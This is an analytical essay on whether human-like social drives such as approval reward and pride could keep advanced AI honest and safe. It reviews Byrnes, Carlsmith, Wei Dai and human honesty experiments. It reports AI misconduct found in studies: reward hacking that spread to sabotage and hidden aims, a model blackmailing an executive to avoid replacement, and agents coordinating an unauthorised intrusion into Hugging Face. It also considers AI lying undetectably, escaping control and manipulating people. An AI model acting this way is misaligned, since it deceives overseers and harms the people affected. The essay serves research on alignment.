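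He replied that in evolution, the pressure worked by changing the brain's reward function over many generations. AI developers normally write the reward function themselves and don't change it during training, so the pressure has nothing similar to act on. This is a good reply to the analogy as the reader stated it, but a weaker one for a model that starts out imitating people, because training then only has to preserve scruples the model already has.

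Another reader suggested, in a post responding to the essay, that people might start with something much simpler than approval reward, such as liking smiles. Children would learn to make people smile, and not to scheme, because the people around them are at least as capable and punish scheming. On that view, an AI needs rewards for real cooperation and help, not a reward function that reads its thoughts. Byrnes was unconvinced that punishment works this way. He pointed out that rebellious teenagers who hate their teachers learn only what they can get away with, rather than learning to be honest with them.

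### Does an AI need human motives to be safe?

Joe Carlsmith thinks researchers may be asking for AI to resemble people too closely. Shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, he wrote the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will give AI a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with those drives would kill everyone.

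Carlsmith partly agrees about the strangeness. He finds some of the reasoning models have written during tests of scheming fairly creepy. But he points out that models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, from human text, before anyone trains their behaviour. By contrast, evolution couldn't direct people's motives specifically at having descendants, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness.

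He also accuses pessimists of treating Sydney as evidence that alignment is hard without treating the rarity of similar cases as evidence that it is easy. When models have deceived people or resisted being shut down in tests, they have mostly done so for reasons a person could understand, such as finishing the task or staying harmless. He had yet to see a worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue some strange long-term goal.

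His main argument is that a safe AI needs to follow instructions and refuse chances to go rogue, but doesn't need values that people would be happy to see it pursue without limit. These refusals are about the AI's actions, so they are more like scruples than goals for the world, and they don't have to work the way human scruples do. Image recognition programs make mistakes that no person would make, but they can still be reliable enough to use.

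If he is right, whether language models feel anything like pride matters less than whether they turn down the dangerous options they actually encounter. Even if an AI refused to hide a failure for reasons we wouldn't understand, the overseer would still get an honest report.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that this solves the problem. An AI with some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't quite rule out, and strange motives make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AI smarter than people to reject power for strange reasons, and would want to stop relying on this quickly.

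### When cheating spreads

In 2025, users complained that o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, lied and cheated. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes objected to calling this reward hacking, since there is no reward to gain once a model is in use. He suggested that o3 might have got some answers right by cheating during training. Alternatively, its training might have been impossible to cheat but still have pushed the model towards caring only about results.

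MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied the first possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They started with a model trained on text and told it about ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew were open to cheating.

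Around the time the model learned to cheat, it began to do worse on every test of other misconduct, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to look well-behaved while hiding harmful aims. Ordinary safety training on chat-like requests made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

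The researchers then told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misconduct fell by 75–90%.

This may resemble how a person's self-image works. Someone who cheats against the rules may come to think of themselves as a cheat and stop caring about the rest of their conduct, but they have nothing to be ashamed of if they had permission to do the same thing. If the comparison holds, the model learned from people that its conduct reflects on who it is.

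The result has a simpler explanation, close to the one the researchers favour. In human writing, people who cheat tend to do other bad things too, so training that makes a model cheat also makes it more likely to write like that sort of person, unless the instructions give an acceptable reason for the cheating.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that 1% of the characters a model could play are dishonest. If cheating is against the rules, dishonest characters cheat half the time and honest ones cheat 1% of the time. If it is allowed, both kinds cheat 90% of the time.

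| | Dishonest characters who cheat | Honest characters who cheat | Chance that a cheat is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating forbidden | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 34% |
| Cheating allowed | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 | 1% |

In this calculation, seeing cheating raises the probability that a character is dishonest from 1% to 34% if cheating is against the rules, but leaves it at 1% if cheating is allowed. The difference comes entirely from whether cheating is allowed, and the calculation includes no concern for what others think.

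The experiment shows that models link an act to the kind of character who would do it, and that permission changes the link. It doesn't show that they value anyone's good opinion. To test for that, researchers could give every model the same permission to cheat, but tell some that their colleagues admire anyone who refuses to cheat even when it's allowed, and tell others that their colleagues don't care. A difference in how much the models cheated would be better evidence of something like pride, though a model could still be predicting how a proud person would act.

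The study also raises a problem for the hopeful argument. If a model learned its good behaviour from people as a package, one kind of cheating that its developers failed to notice might undo much of that package.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its agents when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

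METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked rather than to steal the answers.

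That fits Byrnes's description of AI that pursues results by any available means. The agents appear to have cared about how the test would score them, and whatever they had learned from people about respecting others' property didn't stop 700 of them. Anyone who expects imitation alone to keep capable agents in check has to explain this behavior.

But it is weak evidence about why they did it. They had been asked to hack in the test, so an obedient agent that misunderstood where the test ended might have acted much like a ruthless one. Agents could also want to understand the scoring for several reasons, such as wanting a high score, trying to work out what the task required, or being curious. The agents' messages and written reasoning help to distinguish these motives, but a model's reasoning can leave out what drives it.

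The 700 agents also aren't 700 separate pieces of evidence, because agents that run on the same or similar models and read each other's messages can all make the same mistake. The 500 or so that didn't take part are also hard to interpret, since an agent may have stayed out on principle or just been busy with something else.

If the agents on the message board had picked up a human readiness to go along with a group, they may have been conforming when they joined in, because the group around them consisted of other agents. Byrnes mostly leaves this possibility out of his argument. Researchers could investigate it by running the same test with isolated agents, with agents that see others join in, and with agents that see others object. They would also need to compare a model before and after its reinforcement learning to find out how much that training contributed.

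## Would approval reward restrain an AI far more capable than people?

OpenAI eventually traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, but an AI far more capable than people might never give anyone that chance. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, by Byrnes, considers what could still go wrong if programmers managed to give such an AI approval reward, partly through an imagined argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The optimist claims only that the plan might work, and that this would be better than having no plan.

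### Whom would the AI care about?

A moral circle is the set of beings whose feelings matter to someone. An AI whose circle was too small might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria. If the circle were too large, the AI might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears instead of people.

According to Byrnes, inborn detectors for things like faces, voices and soft touch determine where a person's circle of concern starts. They reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria. People differ on the cases in between, and their views can change. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them once his friends do, and someone who cares about bees may stop once his friends see them as machines. Byrnes speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until some time between 1300 and 800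 BC, which would explain why people there fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, the same detectors can produce very different circles in different cultures.

*Social drives 1* lists several ways sympathy can fail. People may not think about the sufferer at all, may see the sufferer as an automaton, an enemy or someone unimportant, or may convince themselves that the sufferer is doing fine. *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* (Enock, Tipper and Over, 2021) attributes people's biases about what others feel to favouring their own group. That would be mildly good news for AI, because programmers could stop an AI from ever treating people as enemies by keeping its friend setting above zero.

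An AI's concern for people can be positive but very small. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a national security AI that cares less about people the further they are from its own side. If concern falls with the square of the distance, 10,000 people at distance 10 count as much as 100 people at distance 1. If it falls with the fourth power, they count as much as one. The AI would have human-like values in both cases, but in the second it would sacrifice a distant town of 10,000 to save two of its own citizens.

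The toy formula creates another danger because it multiplies the reward by arousal. Hardly anyone could help or harm a very powerful AI, so little would seem to be at stake with any person. Its arousal might fall close to zero, and human approval would then hardly count, much as in Byrnes's account of psychopathy. Another reader compared this to how people ignore birds' preferences when deciding what to eat. Byrnes replied that the answer depends on the design, since programmers could adjust settings that brains may lack. For example, they could fix the arousal for any human at a high value, though this would cause its own problem with flattery.

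### Would it want the approval of other AIs?

A commenter on *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* asked what would happen if an AI sought approval from other AIs instead of from people, and those AIs' values then drifted.

An AI could get most of its approval reward from other AIs simply because it talks to them more than to people. Suppose it gets 99 messages from copies of itself for every message from a person, and approval is equally rewarding from either. The copies would then supply 99% of its approval reward. Programmers could tie the reward to particular people's faces and voices. But the predictor behind the person flag also responds to thoughts alone, and "well done" from a copy looks a lot like "well done" from a person. For the restriction to hold, the predictor would have to learn who is speaking, and the AI would have to keep caring about the difference.

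Wei Dai has raised the related possibility that AIs, after long reflection, might decide to be selfish in what they value and to cooperate only with others that are powerful. They would then cooperate with each other, and people would lose out. Byrnes answered that calculation alone can produce cooperation, but that friendship and compassion are desires in their own right. He doubts that reflection would remove them from a mind that has the drives behind them. He agreed that it is a separate question whether such a mind would direct those feelings at people, AIs or teddy bears.

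### If nobody could ever catch it

The pessimist mainly worries that approval reward works only among equals. People behave well partly because others can catch and shame them. An AI that wanted admiration and had nothing to fear could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more than any human can now.

Byrnes gives evidence for the pessimistic view from his own thinking. He considers himself unusually scrupulous about honesty, and when he is tempted to say something false, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. He pictures this because getting caught is at least possible. A superintelligence could find lies for which getting caught was practically unthinkable.

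The example of the false report makes the disagreement more precise. Admitting failure earned 0.2, a lie that worked earned 1, and a lie that the overseer discovered earned −1. Let p be the chance of discovery, and let c be the shame of lying, which the AI feels even if nobody finds out. Then:

average reward for lying = 1 − 2p − c

As p falls to zero, this becomes 1 − c, so the AI stays honest only if c is more than 0.8. The pessimist thinks c is mostly a faint version of p and will disappear with it, while the optimist thinks c can last without p, as when someone tries to live up to a fictional hero who will never know what they do.

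The required c also depends on how much a lie would gain. If a successful lie earned 1,000 instead of 1, c would have to exceed 999.8. A very capable AI would face far larger temptations than almost any person has. Its pride would have to persist when no one would find out, and also either grow with the possible gain or rule out some acts however large it was.

### What people do when nobody can find out

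Experiments on lying come closest to measuring c. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) had people roll a die in private and report the result. Each person received the reported number in Swiss francs, except that a six earned nothing. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the totals showed how common lying was. If everyone had been honest, about 17% would have reported each number, but 35% reported a five and about 6% reported a six. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that about 39% of people were completely honest and about 20% lied as much as they could.

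*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have made by lying. A desire both to be honest and to seem honest best explained the results. So c appears to be real, but it varies a lot between people and is close to zero for some.

People look worse in experiments on giving. In *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1994), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues gave students envelopes containing ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper. Each student privately took out ten pieces and left the rest for a stranger, so every envelope came back equally thick and even the experimenters couldn't tell who had left what. About two-thirds of the students left nothing. Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011), which combines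 more than a hundred experiments on sharing money with a stranger, reports that about 36% of people gave nothing. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the gap only roughly measures the effect of secrecy.

Will Storr's book *The Status Game* (2021) cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many living donors give a kidney to a relative, which they can hardly do anonymously.

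Researchers have also tested whether people behave better when they feel watched. In *Cues of Being Watched Enhance Cooperation in a Real-World Setting*, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) alternated pictures of eyes and flowers each week above an honesty box for hot drinks. People paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes. But two later meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues (2017) found no reliable effect of such pictures on generosity.

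Real observers have a clearer effect. For *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Larimer sent letters to 80,000 of 180,000 households before an election in Michigan. Turnout was 29.7% among people who got no letter, 32.2% among those told that researchers were studying whether they voted, and 37.8% among those whose letter listed who on their street had voted last time and promised an updated list. The neighbours' opinion therefore mattered about three times as much as that of unknown researchers.

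Together, these studies support both of the opposing views Byrnes describes. Many people stay honest in secret even at a loss to themselves, and many also behave better when someone can see them.

### What power does to people

None of those participants had any power over the people who might have judged them. A closer comparison is the diplomats at the United Nations in New York, who for years could ignore parking tickets without penalty. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, counted more than 150,000 unpaid tickets between 1997 and 2002. Diplomats from Norway and Sweden had none, while those from Kuwait had almost 250 each per year. When the city began taking away offenders' special number plates in late 2002, violations fell by about 98%.

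So some people obeyed a trivial rule for five years although they would not have been punished for breaking it. But the Norwegians had grown up among people who obeyed such rules, they still worked with people from home, and they could have been embarrassed if a colleague saw a ticket on the windscreen.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave people power directly in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*. Leaders in their games decided how much money they and their followers received, and could enrich themselves in ways that made the group poorer overall. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers or more options. In the second, with 240 participants, honest people started out less corrupt, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. This favours the pessimist, because it suggests that starting with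 a good character isn't enough.

The pessimist adds that people also start behaving badly or strangely when they have no social contact, and concludes that pride needs occasional real experiences of approval and of getting caught. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble, but one ruler chosen because he turned out well is weak evidence. The optimist's better reply is that if human pride does need this kind of contact, researchers could find out why and perhaps change the setting responsible. The pessimist doubts that it is just a setting. The judge would go out of date if it never learned from real people, but if it did, the AI could manipulate the people it learned from.

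Evidence from humans applies only partly to AI. It shows that a brain can make lying feel bad even when lying carries no risk, but not how strong that feeling would be in a machine whose drives somebody else had set, or whether it would hold when more than a few francs were at stake. The people in these experiments had also been watched by others all their lives and expected to be watched again an hour later.

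In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Claude Opus 4 the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The model did so 55.1% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it thought it was being tested. This suggests that the model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion it reached, so whatever led it to take the situation seriously may also have led to the blackmail. The model also has no approval reward in Byrnes's sense, so the result is more a warning about imitation than a test of his proposal.

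### Is honesty just a fear of getting caught?

The optimist asks Byrnes to look at his own honesty again. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie, even by someone who wouldn't much mind. Yet when he is confident that he is right, he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public, though he knows it will annoy them and lower their opinion of him. If he simply feared disapproval, disagreeing in public would bother him more than being caught in that lie. He fears failing to be honest and correct, which are part of how he sees himself.

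One commenter thought the pessimist had an answer to this. Someone who is sure he is right may also half expect others to agree eventually, so he could still be seeking their future approval. A case in which he expected never to persuade anyone would distinguish the two explanations.

The distinction between decency and fear of getting caught matters because a ruthless AI that hated risk would wait to act until it had an excellent plan. An overseer watching it behave well for years would be unable to tell that it was waiting and did not have good character.

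After much wavering, Byrnes concludes that some motives resembling virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of set-up. He has in mind pride that grows out of something the AI already enjoys, such as understanding things, rather than out of pleasing a particular person. His support for this is mostly introspection. The lying experiments support the claim that many people feel bad about being dishonest even when nobody else would know, but they don't show which kind of pride causes this. Nobody has tested any version of Byrnes's claim on an agent with anything like a superintelligence's power.

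### Could sympathy win slowly?

Even an AI that never lied might not leave people free to live as they like. Sympathy pushes it towards what Byrnes calls bliss-maxxing, which in the extreme case would mean filling the universe with hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to feel only pleasure. The AI's pride in respecting people's norms and wishes is supposed to prevent that.

The pessimist fears that pride will gradually fail to restrain the AI. If norms forbid the AI to drug people, it might shift those norms little by little, perhaps without intending to, until nobody objected to being drugged. No single shift would break a rule. The optimist replies that an AI motivated by pride could still consider long-term effects. An AI that cared about respecting people would notice that it was slowly changing their culture, see that as bad, and stop.

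A small calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the AI scores each change by:

score = s × pleasure gained − disapproval

Here s is the strength of the AI's sympathy. The distance from today's norms to universal drugged bliss is 1, and moving the full distance adds 10 units of pleasure. Disapproval is 100 times the square of the distance moved, since people mind one large shock more than several small ones. The numbers are invented.

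With s = 1, going there at once scores 10 − 100 = −90, so the AI refuses. But suppose it goes in 100 equal steps, and people's norms catch up after each one. Every step then brings 0.1 in pleasure and 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 in disapproval, so the AI takes all of them. Changing s doesn't prevent this for long, because smaller steps make the disapproval shrink faster than the pleasure. However strong or weak its sympathy is, the AI gets there in the end if its steps are small enough.

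If the AI judges the whole journey by today's norms, a move of distance d scores:

10 × s × d − 100 × d²

This is highest at d = s/20. With s = 1, the AI moves the norms by 5% and stops.

The optimist argues that some intermediate strength of sympathy must work. Overwhelmingly strong sympathy would make the AI ruthlessly maximise pleasure, and vanishingly weak sympathy would have no effect, so a strength somewhere in between should do something useful without overriding everything else. In the calculation, this is true only when the AI judges by today's norms rather than by whatever norms prevail at the time. So a safe strength may exist, but the choice of norms matters more than the strength of the sympathy. Byrnes's pessimist accepts the argument with an "I guess", but points out that it doesn't help much if nobody knows the right strength.

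The optimist also points out that people feel sympathy, yet wouldn't force anyone into a machine that fed them a pleasant illusion. The pessimist agrees about the short term, but thinks humanity may well drift in that direction too, given enough time. Wei Dai finds it plausible that after enough reflection people would choose some kind of wireheading, perhaps a virtual world with artificial friends. The optimist answers that human culture drifts because nobody directs it, whereas a single dominant AI could look ahead. Byrnes thinks the problem isn't hopeless in principle, but the balance could easily go wrong in practice.

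Under this reply, the AI has to be considerate now and also care enough about the distant future to guard it, and these two aims can conflict. The optimist compares the AI to someone who wants their life as a whole to make a good story, in which present kindness and future results both count. The pessimist objects that there will still be trade-offs, and that nothing guarantees future results enough weight.

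### Choosing one's own admirers

People who want approval often find it easier to spend time with those who give it freely than to deserve it. Dai asked Byrnes what stops people from forming a group and admiring each other as much as possible.

Byrnes replied that people do form such groups and enjoy them, but that two things limit the effect. First, guaranteed admiration becomes less exciting. If Zoe thinks you are wonderful whatever you do, dealing with her no longer feels important, so her praise excites you less and you look for someone harder to impress. Second, admirers compete for attention. If Joey wants to talk about trains and Billy about dinosaurs, each wants the other to be excited about his topic, but they can't both talk at once.

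The first of these limits depends on arousal, which gives programmers an awkward choice. If an AI's arousal reflects how much is at stake, flattery gets stale, but everyone's opinion also matters less to the AI once it is powerful enough. If programmers fix its arousal at a high value so that people always matter, flattery never gets stale, and they would need another way to make easy praise count for less, such as giving weight to people who have criticised the AI before.

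The second limit may not hold either, because an AI could let a million users each talk about whatever they liked and get approval from all of them at once.

The AI could also come to imagine a more lenient Hugh through habit, without planning to surround itself with flatterers. Its imagined Hugh might object to such a plan, but he has little chance to object to a habit. Each time the AI pictures Hugh, it could picture him as stern or indulgent, and the indulgent version feels slightly better. That reward makes the indulgent version more likely to come to mind next time, so after many repetitions the AI would have an easygoing judge. People may be doing the same thing when they say that their late grandmother would have understood.

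People could also manipulate the AI. *Social drives 1* points out that if someone cares how you feel, you can influence them by what you feel or pretend to feel. Users would soon learn that they can get what they want from the AI by looking hurt.

### Whose norms would it be proud of?

Even an honest judge can have bad standards. In an essay on why human morality scares him, Dai argues that most people get their values by playing a status game in which displays of virtue earn respect, not by reasoning, and that what counts as virtue depends heavily on local history. The examples he quotes from Storr's book include a taboo among the Malagasy people of Madagascar on eating blind hens. Another is Marie Stopes, a birth control campaigner whom *Guardian* readers voted Woman of the Millennium, who also wanted to stop people she considered unfit from having children.

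An AI with approval reward would presumably compete for whatever the people it most admired were competing for, and could do so far better than they do. Dai worries that people might ask a perfectly obedient AI to make them more moral, meaning that they want fewer doubts about what they already believe. An AI that wanted their approval would readily help them reduce those doubts.

One commenter disagreed with Dai, arguing that people's real values are largely inborn and fairly stable, and that the status game mostly affects which values they claim to have. If so, approval reward would be a poor way to learn those real values, since people approve of others for matching the values they profess.

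Another reader saw an advantage in an AI that cares about approval, because its values could change as people's did. Nobody today would want an AI that still held the colonial values of the 1600s. The same reader admitted that such an AI could also follow a majority into something evil, or end up serving whichever group had captured public opinion.

### Should any value be fixed?

Byrnes calls this the value drift dilemma. If programmers don't fix any values, such as that torture is bad, nobody can predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do fix some, they rule out moral progress on those points, and the AI may break when the world no longer fits the old concepts. In the calculation about sympathy, an AI that judged by the norms of the moment drifted all the way to drugged bliss, while one that judged by today's norms stopped after 5%. Fixing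 the norms of 1700 would likewise have stopped an AI built then from moving much further towards abolishing slavery.

Byrnes dislikes both options but, as with the detector, leans towards letting change continue and trusting the AI's foresight. He also thinks an AI with the right motives would choose to keep them if it could rewrite its own code, though he says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

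One reader proposed building in that foresight by giving the AI a model of how changing itself tends to turn out, which it would consult before accepting a change. It could then refuse a series of harmless-looking steps because they would end in torture. But it shouldn't defend every quirk it started with, so the reader would combine decent initial values with some direct motive to defer to what people say. This again raises the questions of which people the AI should defer to and whether it has already influenced what they say.

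Dai has a more basic objection to trusting the process. He is willing to leave the future to the next generation only if it can't do anything irreversible. Later generations could correct the terrible moral mistakes of earlier ones, but an AI that ruled alone could make its mistakes permanent. Byrnes agrees that this would be a single point of failure for the whole future. But he expects one AI to pull far ahead of the rest whatever people do, and says he is looking for the least bad option.

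## What have researchers proposed instead of copying approval reward?

The least bad option Byrnes has found so far keeps approval reward but tries to control what the AI becomes proud of. His older plan uses no social drives. Programmers would pick a concept from the AI's world model and make the AI want it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues proposed another approach, called assistance games, in which the AI is unsure what people want and so has a reason to let people stop it.

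### Two ways to become proud of knowing about wine

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways Bob, a wine lover, could have become a proud connoisseur. In the first, which Byrnes calls person-first, Bob's friends or favourite celebrities admire connoisseurs, and approval reward makes him want to be one. In the second, desire-first, Bob loves the taste of wine from the start, and the pride comes later. Byrnes sees these as two ends of a spectrum, so a real connoisseur could be somewhere in between.

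Byrnes suggests two mechanisms for the desire-first way. In one, Bob comes to admire other wine lovers and wants to be someone they would admire. Byrnes traces this admiration to arousal. Wine excites Bob, so a stranger who can't stop talking about wine excites him too, and he starts to care about the stranger's opinion.

The other mechanism would explain the eight-year-old who thanked Byrnes for watching him beat a video game boss. Byrnes first described this as a mistake about what other people enjoy. That would be a problem in an AI, because a clever one would soon correct the mistake and might lose its pride as well. He now leans towards thinking that a person's own excitement carries over into their thoughts about someone else, even when they know the other person doesn't share it. An AI could keep this trait however much it learned. Byrnes is still quite uncertain, but considers it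 an important question to settle.

### Why start from a dislike of confusion?

In the person-first approach, an AI that admires Hugh may only learn to impress him. Suppose Hugh praises 100 reports, of which 80 are honest and 20 only look honest. An AI that learned to make a good impression on Hugh would have been praised all 100 times, 20 more than an AI that learned to be honest.

The desire-first way could start from a reward that doesn't depend on Hugh. Programmers would make confusion unpleasant for the AI and understanding pleasant. This alone wouldn't make the AI safe, because understanding the facts helps with almost any goal, including fraud. Byrnes hopes that the love of understanding would lead to pride in finding and sharing the truth, much as Bob's love of wine led to pride in being a connoisseur. The AI would then think less of itself for lying to Hugh, even if Hugh believed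 the lie.

He thinks kindness may develop in a similar way. Everyone learns that compassionate people are good to have around, and he suggests this turns into pride in being compassionate.

The evidence for this is mainly Byrnes's own temperament and his impression that many people who do good work on AI safety share it. This is a biased sample, because he is unlikely to think a brilliant liar does good work. Psychologists could test the idea by measuring how much people dislike being confused, then having them roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they report. If Byrnes is right, people who dislike confusion more should lie less, even after accounting for how much they care about other people's approval.

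### A plan its inventor finds convoluted

Byrnes admits that if he knew a lot about AI but nothing about people, he would never suggest this design. Programmers would have to label the AI's concepts of human feelings, turn them into pride through approval reward, add a separate reward for clearing up confusion, and count on the two systems interacting in the right way.

His inner pessimist finds it terrifying to expect such a complicated plan to survive new technologies, enormous power and an AI that can rewrite itself. His inner optimist replies that the plan may only look complicated because nobody has found the right way to describe it. If studying people has revealed one useful design that nobody would otherwise have invented, there may be others. The optimist would look for a general language for innate drives that could express this plan in a few lines. Programmers might also find a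 third way to produce pride, by reading the AI's thoughts and intervening directly.

The pessimist has the better argument for now, because the most important part, the link to pride, could fail without anyone noticing. If the reward for understanding worked but that link didn't, the AI would think clearly but have no scruples. It could still explain things as well as an honest AI, at least on subjects where it had no reason to lie.

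### The disagreeable nerd

Byrnes calls the AI he hopes to get from this a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not change them. It would think about how the world could protect itself from a dangerous superintelligence and discuss the options with people. He says this is his favourite plan, but that he hates it and expects it to fail.

The AI has to be disagreeable because ordinary helpfulness can lead to sycophancy. Most people don't think it is kind to keep arguing with someone who would rather agree to disagree. An AI that took pride in being helpful in the usual sense might therefore let Hugh persist in a dangerous mistake.

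Byrnes tests each plan against three sets of constraints. The technical constraints concern whether programmers know how to give an AI the motivation the plan calls for. The strategic ones come from his assumption that other groups will soon have the same technology, so the AI must help make the world safe from a hostile superintelligence within months. An AI that safely cures cancer fails this test because it does nothing about other companies' AIs. The third set covers ethics and public acceptance, since a plan is no use unless people are willing to carry it out.

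| What the AI wants to do | Can programmers build it? | Would it protect the world in time? | Would people accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the truth and advise people | He has a vague idea how | Only if people believe it and act | Probably |
| Work out what to do, then do it alone | Harder, because the AI's own idea of a good future would decide everything | He is fairly confident it would | Maybe, if its makers didn't expect it to take control |
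| Solve one engineering problem, such as copying a human brain into software | No easier than building the adviser | He can't think of a problem that would be enough | Not if the solution were illegal or sounded crazy |

The adviser's main weakness is that people may not act on its advice. Byrnes believes that protecting the world will require something drastic and unpopular. If the AI agreed and said so, he doubts people would be convinced enough to act. The AI might gain credibility by making good forecasts or proving theorems. Being very persuasive would also help, but it would make the AI more dangerous if it was wrong.

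This AI would have to care about the future enough not to neglect the important questions, but not so much that it would escape and take matters into its own hands. Byrnes tentatively thinks this middle ground exists, because some people seem to be in it. He says he wouldn't want to be a benevolent dictator even if he could, because the responsibility sounds terrifying. But he has never faced that choice, and in the experiments on leaders, honest people became more corrupt once they had power.

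One reader asked how such an AI would choose what to think about. The reader suspected that people choose subjects by an unconscious calculation about status, which the AI wouldn't have. Byrnes answered that the AI should have some long-term goals, as long as it also enjoyed figuring things out and had principles it was proud of.

### Could fear of risk produce honest advice?

Another reader of the *Notes* suggested a simpler way to get good advice, based on *Risk-Averse AIs*, by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. Programmers would give the AI steeply diminishing returns, so that a galaxy would be worth only slightly more to it than a few hundred dollars. It would prefer a small, certain payment to a risky attempt to take over the world. In one example, according to the reader, this reduced the payment needed to get good work from an AI from 2% of the universe to $1.99.

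Byrnes replied with an example in which a company asks its AI how to stop a rival's dangerous AI, and pays it $500 if the answer sounds good. The AI has three options:

- Rebel, which has a 50% chance of giving it everything and otherwise ends in disaster with no payment.
- Give advice that sounds good but won't work, which earns $500 for certain, followed by disaster.
- Give honest advice, which earns $500 and prevents the disaster if people accept it, but otherwise ends in disaster with no payment.

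An AI that would give up rebellion for the certain $500 has the same reason to choose the advice that sounds good. Honest advice is also worse for the AI than rebellion unless people would accept the advice more than half the time. The reader disputed these odds and thought an honest effort to reduce the danger would almost certainly help. Whoever is right, risk aversion gives the AI no particular reason to tell the truth.

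### Making an AI want a chosen concept

Byrnes's other plan skips social drives. He describes it in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) without claiming that it would work. The AI first learns about the world, for example by watching a huge amount of video. Programmers then find the pattern in its world model that stands for something they want it to value, such as human flourishing, and change its value function so that plans containing this pattern seem attractive.

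An essay by a supporter, *we have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, describes the plan as activating the concept in the part of the AI that learns, then setting the connections from that part to the part that judges. The supporter thinks the plan is unusually specific and practical and deserves more attention.

To find the pattern, people could label moments in the videos when someone is flourishing or says the words "human flourishing", then train a detector on these labels. The programmers could then stop the detector's learning and let the AI act on a desire for whatever activates the detector.

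They could also use several detectors, but adding up the scores would be risky. Suppose three detectors rate two plans, with invented numbers:

| | Useful | Honest | Under human control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Plan B | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 2.3 |

Plan B wins on total score although it is dishonest and escapes human control. Byrnes suggests making very high scores count for less, or requiring a minimum score on each detector. A minimum of 0.5 would rule out plan B.

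The experiments on emotions in language models offer some support for this plan. But making a model write happily is very different from making a planning agent want people to be happy, and nobody has shown that an agent would keep that desire as it learned more.

### Why Byrnes has lost faith in it

One difficulty is that videos show other people's behaviour, so an AI that watches Alice deceive Bob may learn to dislike deception in general without learning to avoid deceiving people itself. It might even deceive someone to prevent two other deceptions. Byrnes would like an AI to be more reluctant to do something bad itself than to let it happen, because such an AI would tend to do nothing when in doubt.

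Programmers could label the AI's own actions instead, but then they would have to let it act before its motives were safe. This would also bring back the risk that the AI learns to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying. One reader proposed showing the AI labelled videos of itself, since people may learn who they are partly from how their friends see them. The labels would still cover only the lies that the labellers had noticed.

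The larger problem arises as the world changes. An AI that looks for whatever best matches its concept of human flourishing might stop society from ever changing, because any change would make the match worse. It might also decide that a modified version of The Sims, a game about simulated people, matches better than anything it could achieve with real people.

Byrnes has considered adding an alarm that would make the AI reject any plan involving an unfamiliar case. If the alarm went off too often, the AI would do nothing, which is mostly harmless. But its developer would be tempted to make the alarm less sensitive until the AI did something useful, and by then the alarm might no longer offer much protection.

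The AI could ask people about unfamiliar cases instead. If an automatic system asked, people would have to interpret billions of numbers each time, and it might ask very often. If the AI itself wanted to ask, it could explain the question properly. But "ask people when unsure" is another concept that could fail in an unfamiliar case. It leaves unclear whether a leading question counts as asking, or what the AI should do if the supervisor is drunk.

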